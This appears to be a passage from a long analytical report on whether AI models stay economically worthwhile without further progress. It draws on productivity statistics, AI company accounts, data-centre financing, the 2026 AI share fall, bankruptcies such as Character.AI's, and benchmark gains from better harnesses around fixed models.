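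Payment records are better evidence than surveys, because a firm can say it values a tool without paying for it. TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* reports that 12.8% of small business customers of Capital on Tap, a credit card provider, paid for AI tools in 2026, up from 1.1% in 2023. They spent an average of £75.60 a quarter, or about £300 a year. More than a quarter of them paid for two or more providers, and some may have forgotten to cancel a trial. In a survey by a business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), 78% of small firms using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth. The card payments also suggest that small firms find AI useful.

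### The faint trace in economic statistics

Widespread use of a helpful tool should eventually raise output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from investment and would fade if companies stopped building, so they are not evidence that using the models is worthwhile.

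Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators for signs that AI is transforming the economy. In July it found no break in the growth of output or productivity. Its strongest signals were increases in capital's share of income and in the share of firms' assets made up of software and research, but both continue older trends. However, the lab is looking for explosive growth, and AI could cover its server costs with a far smaller effect on the economy.

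Firms also report modest effects from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *High hopes* (Klement on Investing, 2026) puts the average productivity gain in this survey at about 0.3% over the three years. The executives expected a 1.4% gain over the next three years.

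The Bank of England reached a similar figure in its November 2026 report. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the Bank as finding that UK firms think AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% in three years, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. An effect this small would not be visible in a national growth rate, which changes by more than that from quarter to quarter for other reasons. AI has had little effect on jobs either. Among British firms using AI to improve their operations, 63% told the ONS that their headcount had not changed, 6% that it had fallen and 1% that it had risen.

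The effect is easier to find in comparisons between industries. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Keynes describes research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis in which economists asked American workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Productivity growth had sped up the most in industries whose workers reported the largest time savings. Subtracting the earlier trend is meant to account for innovative industries that were already growing faster, but it can't rule out other changes that happened to affect the same industries.

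Bank of England staff see tentative signs of the same thing in Britain. Software and IT consulting firms added 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2023–25, ten times their contribution in the decade before the pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England*. Job vacancies fell by 15% over three years in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 6% in the least exposed. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post by one of the bank's staff, cautions that the wider information and communication sector contributed more in 2010–19 than it does now, mainly because telecoms improved so quickly then.

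### How wide use and small gains can both be true

A rough formula connects the two:

Gain in output per worker ≈ a × s × r

The gain in output from AI is the share of workers who use it, multiplied by the share of their working time that it saves and the share of that saved time that they turn into extra output. Eurozone AI users told the ECB that they save a median of three hours a week, nearly 8% of their working time. About 36% of UK workers use AI, according to figures that the ONS cites. If they save as much time as eurozone users report, and turn all of it into output, the gain is 0.36 × 0.08, or 2.9%. British firms report a gain of 0.5%.

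The gap could mean that workers turn only a sixth of the time they save into output. They may spend the rest polishing emails that were already good enough, or go home earlier, which is worth something to them. It could also mean that they save less time than they think, as in the trials where doctors and programmers overestimated their savings. If workers turn all the time they save into output (r = 1), the true saving would be about 1.4% of users' working time, which is plausible for light use. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week and finishes each task in 30% less time saves about 40 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

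Gains in one part of a job are also limited by the parts that have not changed. The economist Charles Jones calls these parts weak links, according to a summary on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so making all of it free would help, but the economy would still need buildings, energy and food. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Within a firm, if AI cuts a week of coding to a day but customers still take a month to approve the design, the project finishes only a little earlier.

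National statistics also miss some of the benefit. Among manufacturers, retailers and hotels that use AI, free software is the most common choice, and the ONS says GDP may not capture tools with no market price. Firms may also need years to reorganise their work around a new tool before they see a gain, and the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, expects this delay with AI. If AI progress stalled, firms could continue reorganising around the models they already had.

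None of this shows that the models are worth their cost, but a gain too small to notice in GDP can still be much larger than the bill. UK output is roughly £3 trillion a year, so a 0.5% gain is £15 billion, or about £440 for each of some 34 million workers. The small firms in Capital on Tap's data that pay for AI spend about £300 a year per firm. Heavier use needs a much larger gain to cover its cost. A programmer who uses $20 of tokens a day spends about $5,000 a year, far more than the average gain of £440 per worker.

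Executives reported the 0.5% gain, and they may overstate it because they chose the tools. The true gain could be zero, and the national accounts would not show this. The aggregate figures are therefore good evidence against forecasts of a rapid transformation, but weak evidence for or against condition 2. The St Louis comparison and the card payments are modest evidence against condition 2.

### Waymo's driverless cars

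Driverless taxis are easier to judge than chatbots, partly because every mile they drive is recorded, while nobody records what happens after a chatbot answers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

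Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers are chosen, since city streets and freeways have different accident rates. But the gap is too wide for a moderately different choice to close. The distance driven, 270 million miles, is still too short to compare deaths, because at the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three.

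Waymo's cars also make mistakes that human drivers rarely make. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, but its cars were still running on city streets a week after the California ban. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

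Waymo's safety record is strong evidence against the fear that driverless cars would be dangerous, but it doesn't address Doctorow's objection that remote supervisors can outnumber the drivers they replace. Fares have to pay for the cars, their upkeep and any remote staff, and the crash figures don't measure those costs. The recalls also show that a driving system needs continual repair, even if its basic ability never improves again.

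Waymo's cars, like the breast-screening software in the Swedish trial, would be an exception to a dead end, but they are built to do one job, so they don't settle how useful language models are.

### Results that remain when the model is switched off

Continuing applications of AI, such as taxi services, chatbots and coding assistants, end when somebody turns off the software, but results such as proofs and finished programs remain. Someone who claims only that today's AI systems will fall out of use has to deny the value of the continuing applications, which is condition 2. Someone who claims that AI will leave nothing useful behind also has to deny the value of the results.

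The clearest result is in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents the proof, which also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. By 19 October there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

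Lean checks a proof by ordinary calculation, without AI, so anyone can repeat the check after every language model has gone. Conditions 2 and 5 tend to go together, because unreliable models would also have done unreliable work. A proof that Lean accepts is an exception, because it stays correct even if the model that found it was often wrong about other things. Mathematicians can build on the theorem at once, but it may never earn anyone any money.

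An attack on a cipher can be useful just because it prevents a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength. A strength of n bits means an attacker needs about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so halving a 128-bit strength, for example, would cut the work from about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> steps to 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

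The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage, and a government that might have relied on it for decades now won't. That benefit is permanent, even if no AI model remains available.

Solutions to historical ciphers are a smaller example of what AI has produced. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. A reader can usually check such a solution by applying the key, because a wrong key rarely turns a long message into sensible text. Historians will have the decoded letters whatever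 happens to AI, though the letters will matter to few other people.

Drugs could be worth far more, but the best-known example is still being tested. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung-scarring treatment it found with AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) describes this as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before a company applies for approval, and many drugs fail it. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, so rentosertib is still only a possible result. If it works, factories can make it without AI.

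Software is the largest category by far. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues) estimates that AI wrote 29% of American programmers' new Python code by the end of 2024. If that is right, a great deal of AI-written code is already running in banks, shops and hospitals. Most of that code does not call a model when it runs, so it would keep working if the models disappeared. Some programs would stop working, such as a customer service program that sends every question to a chatbot, but these are better classed as continuing applications.

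Code does not come with a complete check, as a proof does, and programs need changes for as long as people use them. The trial in which new developers extended code written with AI found no extra difficulty, but it covered only one small application. If AI-written code has many more faults than people have noticed, its owners would find them over years of repairs. Even then, condition 5 would hold only if most of the AI-written code now in use cost its owners more to keep running than it was worth to them.

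## Company accounts and financial markets

Investors fund much of the next generation of models and data centres, so a financial crash could stall AI progress (condition 1). It would not necessarily end the use of existing models (condition 2), which customers' payments support. Even if losses bankrupt a company, a new owner can keep running its models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

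Anthropic's accounts are the clearest, because it had to publish them in autumn 2026 before it sold shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) give the main figures, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds the operating loss for 2025. OpenAI has not published a filing. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, its 2025 figures come from audited accounts that Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The operating result in the table is revenue minus the costs of doing business. The net result also includes items such as changes in the value of debts.

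| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | −60.4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | worse than −8 | −41.9 |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | −66.3 |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −23.3 |

Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting effect. Investors had lent the company money through convertible notes, which they can exchange for shares. As the company's estimated value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to this effect. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion.

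The operating results are a better guide, and they are close to break-even. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than long-term ones. Its total computing bill that quarter was about $10 billion, which seems to include training. Revenue exceeded that bill by about $7 billion, so it would have covered the computing cost of serving customers even if none of the bill was for training. Staff, sales and everything else cost another $7.5 billion.

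Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company has paid to serve its customers:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, a Turkish press report, puts Anthropic's margin at minus 94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 to earn each dollar, and projects 50% for 2025. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an outside estimate based on computing data, puts the margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. Both sources are less reliable than the audited accounts, but together they indicate that Anthropic went from losing money on its customers to making money on them within two years. Doctorow's objection that every new customer increases the losses no longer seems to fit Anthropic.

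OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and nearly half of the money went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. The accounts do not show how much of this paid for training. OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since. In October 2026 it told investors that annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

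Some of this revenue may not last. The Week reports that "a significant portion" of Anthropic's customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture funding, which a crash would cut off. Reuters found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which resold its models to other businesses and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. The Week's statement that Anthropic relies on Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft for almost half its revenue is therefore misleading.

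Anthropic's long-term contracts are a bigger danger to its investors. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on compute, in contracts that run until 2045. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that about $450 billion of this was due over seven to ten years and that Anthropic could not cancel most of it. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

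A stall would make that revenue harder to keep. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper rivals would probably catch up. Anthropic would then have to cut its prices while still owing its suppliers as much as before. That could bankrupt the company without making its models any less useful.

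### The bill for the data centres

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in.

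*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the five companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and over $800 billion in 2026, when it exceeds their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They have to borrow the difference or find partners to pay it. The Week reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025. The most indebted companies are smaller ones such as CoreWeave, which rent out data centres only for AI. The publicly listed ones together owe about $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue.

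The Week also says that AI firms would need $3.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to justify the spending. It doesn't name a source, but the figure matches a Columbia Business School model described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The model starts from announced American projects and allows for developers cancelling or shrinking some of them. In its central scenario, 188 gigawatts of new capacity are in operation by 2032, after nearly $9 trillion of investment. This capacity would have to earn $3.55 trillion a year once its business is mature, which could be after 2032.

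Van Nieuwerburgh, who also works at Columbia, estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, including $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years, the rest lasts twenty, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each gigawatt costs about $7.1 billion a year. Equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of that, buildings and power infrastructure for $0.65 billion, and electricity for $0.88 billion. The Columbia model requires revenue of about $18.9 billion per gigawatt. The remaining $11.8 billion would have to cover everything else, including staff, model development, interest and profit, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about those items.

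The consultancy Bain has a rival estimate that uses a simpler method. The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026) explains that Bain expects global spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. Bain assumes that this will be a quarter of revenue, as it is for cloud providers, so the industry would need revenue of $6 trillion a year. If companies could afford to spend half their revenue on infrastructure, they would need $3 trillion. Bain expects existing kinds of AI service to earn $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

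OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $118 billion a year in autumn 2026, around 3% of the Columbia figure. Even with other companies' AI sales included, the gap is enormous, so investors have good reason to doubt that the whole programme will pay off. However, both estimates are mostly about data centres that nobody has built yet. If construction stopped, the industry would need far less revenue, and the running cost of existing models would stay the same.

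### The fall in AI shares

Investors' doubts lowered share prices in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell by 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers. By about the end of the month, Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had dropped 38% from its peak, and Oracle and CoreWeave had each fallen 70%, The Week reports. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, gives a fall of 46% for Nvidia over seven weeks. The shares had recovered a little by the time of The Week's count, which probably explains the difference.

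Not all of this was a judgement on AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal in November, and the company has since reinstated him. His departure mattered beyond Nvidia because the company had invested billions in firms that buy or rent its chips. The Bank for International Settlements found that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies, according to The Week. If an investor like Nvidia cuts back, some of its customers can no longer pay.

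Professional investors were also worried about overspending. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, the share who thought companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points, and 52% predicted that at least one of the biggest AI infrastructure companies would announce cutbacks by the following May. Stringham (2026) cites these results in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* and argues that they do not mean AI is worthless. Stringham's firm sells help with AI projects, but the argument is sound because these results are about spending, not whether AI is useful.

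Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, during a market decline. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, plus $26 billion in a private sale. Orders were about six times the number of shares available. The shares closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares promised but not yet issued. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

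### Marcus's argument and the replies to it

Gary Marcus warned in 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he thought the fall was proving him right. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he argues that AI companies have no lasting advantage over one another because they use similar techniques and data, so competition pushes prices down. He says little profit is left after the cost of serving customers and the rising cost of training, and cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. He adds that unreliable models have disappointed many business users, and that much of the industry has depended on finance from Nvidia. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

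Marcus's account of prices is well supported. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Marcus is also right that Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one quarter so far.

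In October, Mowshowitz had already disputed Marcus's claim that Anthropic had no chance of meeting its projections. He considers the projections modest and Anthropic profitable by the measures that matter most, and he offered to bet on it. The Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan says that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. Use did grow over the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, much slower than the 145% growth of the quarter before.

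The listing also went better than Marcus expected. He had written that Anthropic would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and three days before the listing he wrote in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble looked finished. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion on the broader count of its shares, and buyers pushed the price higher on the first day. Investors were still willing to fund a leading company during a crash, though this doesn't show that they were right to. PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares.

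Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* agrees with Marcus that OpenAI and Anthropic will not earn trillions. Its reason counts against a dead end, because it argues that cheap open-weight models can already do most of what people and firms want. It estimates that one such model could write 75 papers of 20 pages each for 47 cents in total. This estimate ignores the cost of checking the papers, and the claim that almost nobody needs the expensive models is doubtful. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. Many customers evidently thought Anthropic's models were worth a much higher price.

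### Whether a shortage of money could stop progress

Falling prices pose a serious risk of ending progress (condition 1) because profits have to pay for training. If competition drove prices down to the cost of running the models, the only money for better models would be what investors were willing to lose.

The cost of keeping up the present pace also grows quickly. Claude 5.5 cost $10 billion. If each later generation costs 2.8 times as much as the last, in line with the yearly growth in training costs that Hobbs and colleagues reported, the next three would cost about $28 billion, $78 billion and $220 billion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash after the listing at about $230 billion. Even if the company spent its cash on nothing else, that would pay for the first two generations but not the third as well.

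Others reach similar conclusions about the whole industry. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, JPMorgan expects data centres to need more than $1.4 trillion of funding in 2030, which is more than current markets can supply. *The tension between AI and productivity* argues that investment costs would become unaffordable within a decade if models kept growing at their present pace. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) warns that even the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending.

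These are good reasons to expect spending to grow more slowly, but a ten-year stall would need much more. If the five large companies halved their capital spending, it would return to roughly its 2025 level, and models improved quickly that year. Developers could also keep finding better algorithms with a fixed amount of compute, though probably more slowly.

Investors would also have to stay away for a decade. According to Stanford figures cited by Huxiu, worldwide private investment in AI fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, but by 2025 it had risen to 2.4 times its 2021 level. The market fall of 2026 may be worse because it involves more debt. But a crash on Nasdaq would not necessarily affect the state and local government funds that provide much of China's AI funding. By one count that Huxiu reports, Chinese AI companies raised about 308 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, twice as much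 as in the whole of 2025.

### What a bankruptcy would do to the models and chips

Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under a court's protection while it sells its assets or renegotiates its debts. CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports that the company planned to keep its service running during the sale and to close it if nobody wanted to take it on.

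According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, backed by the venture fund Octave, won the auction for Character.AI's app and business. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that the new owner plans to keep operating the platform, and that investors once valued Character.AI at over $1 billion. A Delaware court must still approve the sale at a hearing that begins on 7 December, and a group of US states objects to the transfer of users' private conversations.

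Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about 70 cents per user, which a new owner would have to cover through subscriptions, advertisements or lower costs. Training cannot be the main reason for the loss, because Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reported in 2025 that Character.AI had largely stopped building its own large models and relied on open ones instead. The company also faced lawsuits over alleged harm to children and had banned teenagers from its chatbots. Its case gives the sceptics some support, since it shows that a popular chatbot can lose money even when its models are free. It also shows that a buyer may still want such a chatbot.

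The bankruptcy of a frontier company would differ because such a company owns its model files but rents most of its chips, so the two would end up in different hands. A new owner could copy the files at almost no cost, and would pay based on what it expected to earn from them, regardless of the billions spent on training. Large cloud companies would be the obvious buyers. Amazon and Google already sell Anthropic's models through their own services, so they have the machines and billing systems. Competition authorities might object to a sale to a direct rival.

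If an AI company failed, a buyer might not keep its product. Huxiu found that in every period since the 1980s, other companies absorbed 60% to 80% of the AI firms in its database that ceased to be independent. But buyers often want the staff more than the product. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, and the company continued without them.

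The chips would belong to the cloud company, or to lenders if that company also failed. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that much of the debt depends on a few tenants and on the uncertain resale value of equipment. Doctorow suggested that a buyer might pay a tenth of the original price. On the assumptions above, equipment, buildings and electricity cost $7.1 billion a year per gigawatt at full price. If everything except electricity cost a tenth as much, the total would be $1.5 billion, and the same answers could be about 80% cheaper.

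This discount would be temporary. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. Many chips work for longer, but a buyer who wanted to run a model for ten years would probably have to replace them at least once. The buyer would then need enough revenue to cover nearly the full cost of new equipment, unless chips had become cheaper.

Companies with income from outside AI could keep serving customers through a crash. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn money from advertising, cloud services, software or shopping, whereas Anthropic says nearly all its revenue comes from AI. Alphabet's and Meta's negative free cash flow comes mainly from construction, which they could cut back while their existing data centres kept running. They might still close an AI service that lost money, but they wouldn't have to close a profitable one to pay for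 the others.

Open-weight models provide a firmer guarantee, because no creditor or court can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so users would lose about four months of progress if every closed model disappeared at once. Someone would still have to host the open models, and customers would have to pay for it.

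### What share prices measure

Suppose a task is worth v to a user after allowing for errors, costs c to run, and sells for p. Then:

User's gain = v − p

Seller's margin = p − c

Total gain = v − c

The price does not affect the combined gain to the user and the seller. In the earlier example with cheap errors, v was $16 and c was $0.50. If the seller charges $3, the user gains $13 and the seller $2.50. If a price war cuts the price to $0.60, the user gains $15.40 and the seller $0.10. The seller's margin falls by 96%, and its shares would probably collapse, but the combined gain is still $15.50.

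Under Condition 2, v is no greater than c for nearly every task. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, which come from p − c, the number of tasks sold, and the costs of training and construction, so they are good evidence of whether investors will get their money back and how easily companies can raise more. But they are weak evidence of how much users benefit, because a fall in either p or v reduces profits.

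Changes in AI use after price cuts can help distinguish a price war from a loss of usefulness. If users found the models worthless, price cuts would not bring in much business. OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use, and Anthropic's revenue grew in a quarter when both companies cut prices. This evidence fits a price war better. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* quotes the investor Gavin Baker as saying that lower margins for model makers benefit every other part of the industry, including software. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that the average pure AI share has fallen 53%, and expects model makers to become like railways or electricity companies while the firms that use AI do best.

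Revenue would be a less reliable guide after a crash. Start-ups that had lost their funding would stop buying AI whether or not it helped them, so sales could fall sharply for a year or two without any change in v. Rents for used chips would give a clearer sign. If many chips stood idle when their owners charged little more than the cost of electricity, that would be direct evidence for condition 2, because it would mean people did not want the models even at close to the lowest possible price.

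## What happens to AI systems when no better model arrives

Guthmann (2026) described something close to a stall in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a September 2026 question on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Guthmann asked how much benefit the world would lose if developers stopped training frontier models, or slowed down heavily, while other work on AI went on. In this scenario, anyone could download models as good as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, and a team could still adjust them each year with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train them. People could also improve the software around the models, reorganise companies and run data centres more efficiently.

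These activities determine whether better engineering around fixed models fails to make the models worth running (condition 3). They also affect whether systems decay, or their owners withdraw them, faster than people adapt them (condition 4).

The loss from a pause could be very large. Krier (2026) argues that if growth in income per person rose from 2% to 2.1% for a single year and then fell back, the gain would add up to roughly a trillion dollars, because output would stay higher for good. That figure fits an economy the size of America's, where 0.1% of $30 trillion is $30 billion a year, and with 2% growth the total passes $1 trillion after about 26 years. But this loss is relative to continued progress, so the world could lose trillions by stopping and still have models worth paying for.

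### An estimate with ability held fixed

Anthropic has estimated what existing models could add to American productivity over ten years if neither the models nor people's skill in using them improved. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and judge how long a professional would need for each task without AI, and how long the user took with it. On these estimates the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, which cut the time by about 80%. A standard formula turns the savings on tasks into a gain for the economy:

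Productivity gain = Σ (occupation's share of all wages × task's share of the occupation's time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

The sum covers every task, and tasks that never came up in the conversations count as zero. If an occupation earned 1% of all wages and spent 23% of its time on code, saving 80% of that time would add 0.01 × 0.23 × ln 5, or about 0.37%. Anthropic spreads its total over the ten years in which it assumes every firm adopts AI, which gives 1.8% a year.

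That figure is almost certainly too high, because the conversations do not show how long people spend checking and repairing the output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year to account for tasks at which Claude fails, and then to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, or 6% to 8% over the decade, to account for essential parts of jobs that AI cannot speed up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the model that supplied the time estimates. But even a fifth of the lowest figure would be 0.12 points a year, about what British firms already report.

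### Better software around the same model

The program around a model is its harness. It contains the standing instructions, the tools the model may call, the way results come back to the model, and the rules for trimming a conversation that has grown too long. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines the task of improving a harness H while the model M stays fixed:

Find the H that maximises J(M, H) = E[r(τ, x)]

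Here x is a task, τ is the full record of what the model did on it, and r is the score for that record. A coding agent can do the search by reading earlier versions of the harness, their scores and the logs of failed runs, then proposing a revision. Researchers test the best version on tasks not used in the search.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two harnesses for the same model on 169 programming tasks. The model could hold only 20,480 tokens of conversation and had 480 seconds for each attempt. One harness supplied the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 with the first harness to 72 with the second, which also helped three other models without retuning.

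*MolHop* (2026) gave models a harder task, designing a molecule that has a new core structure but keeps the properties of an existing drug. The models first had one attempt without help, then several turns in a search environment with tools and feedback. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex using records of its earlier runs, and *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) did something similar for a model that searches for information.

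| Study | Fixed model | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A coding model | Repairing software, little room for conversation | 25% | 43% |
| *MolHop* | Grok-4.6 | Redesigning drug molecules | 41% | 64% |
| *MolHop* | DeepSeek-Flash-V4.1 | Redesigning drug molecules | 15.5% | 52.5% |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Work in a computer terminal | 72% | 81% |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Financial analysis | 60% | 77% |
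| *Pistis Technical Report* | Pistis-27B-Agentic | Search | 26.8% | 28.6% |

In the drug experiment, the weaker model did better with tools than the stronger one did without them, as Raffel suspected of his own example. But the largest gains in the table start from poor baselines. A chemist in 2026 would not restrict a model to a single attempt without tools, and 20,480 tokens is a very tight limit when hosts already process book-length documents. The finance scores would also fit a test of only 30 tasks, which would make the gain five tasks. The Pistis gain of under two points may be closer to what a better harness adds when the existing one is already decent, although the Pistis harness gave GPT-5.5 four points.

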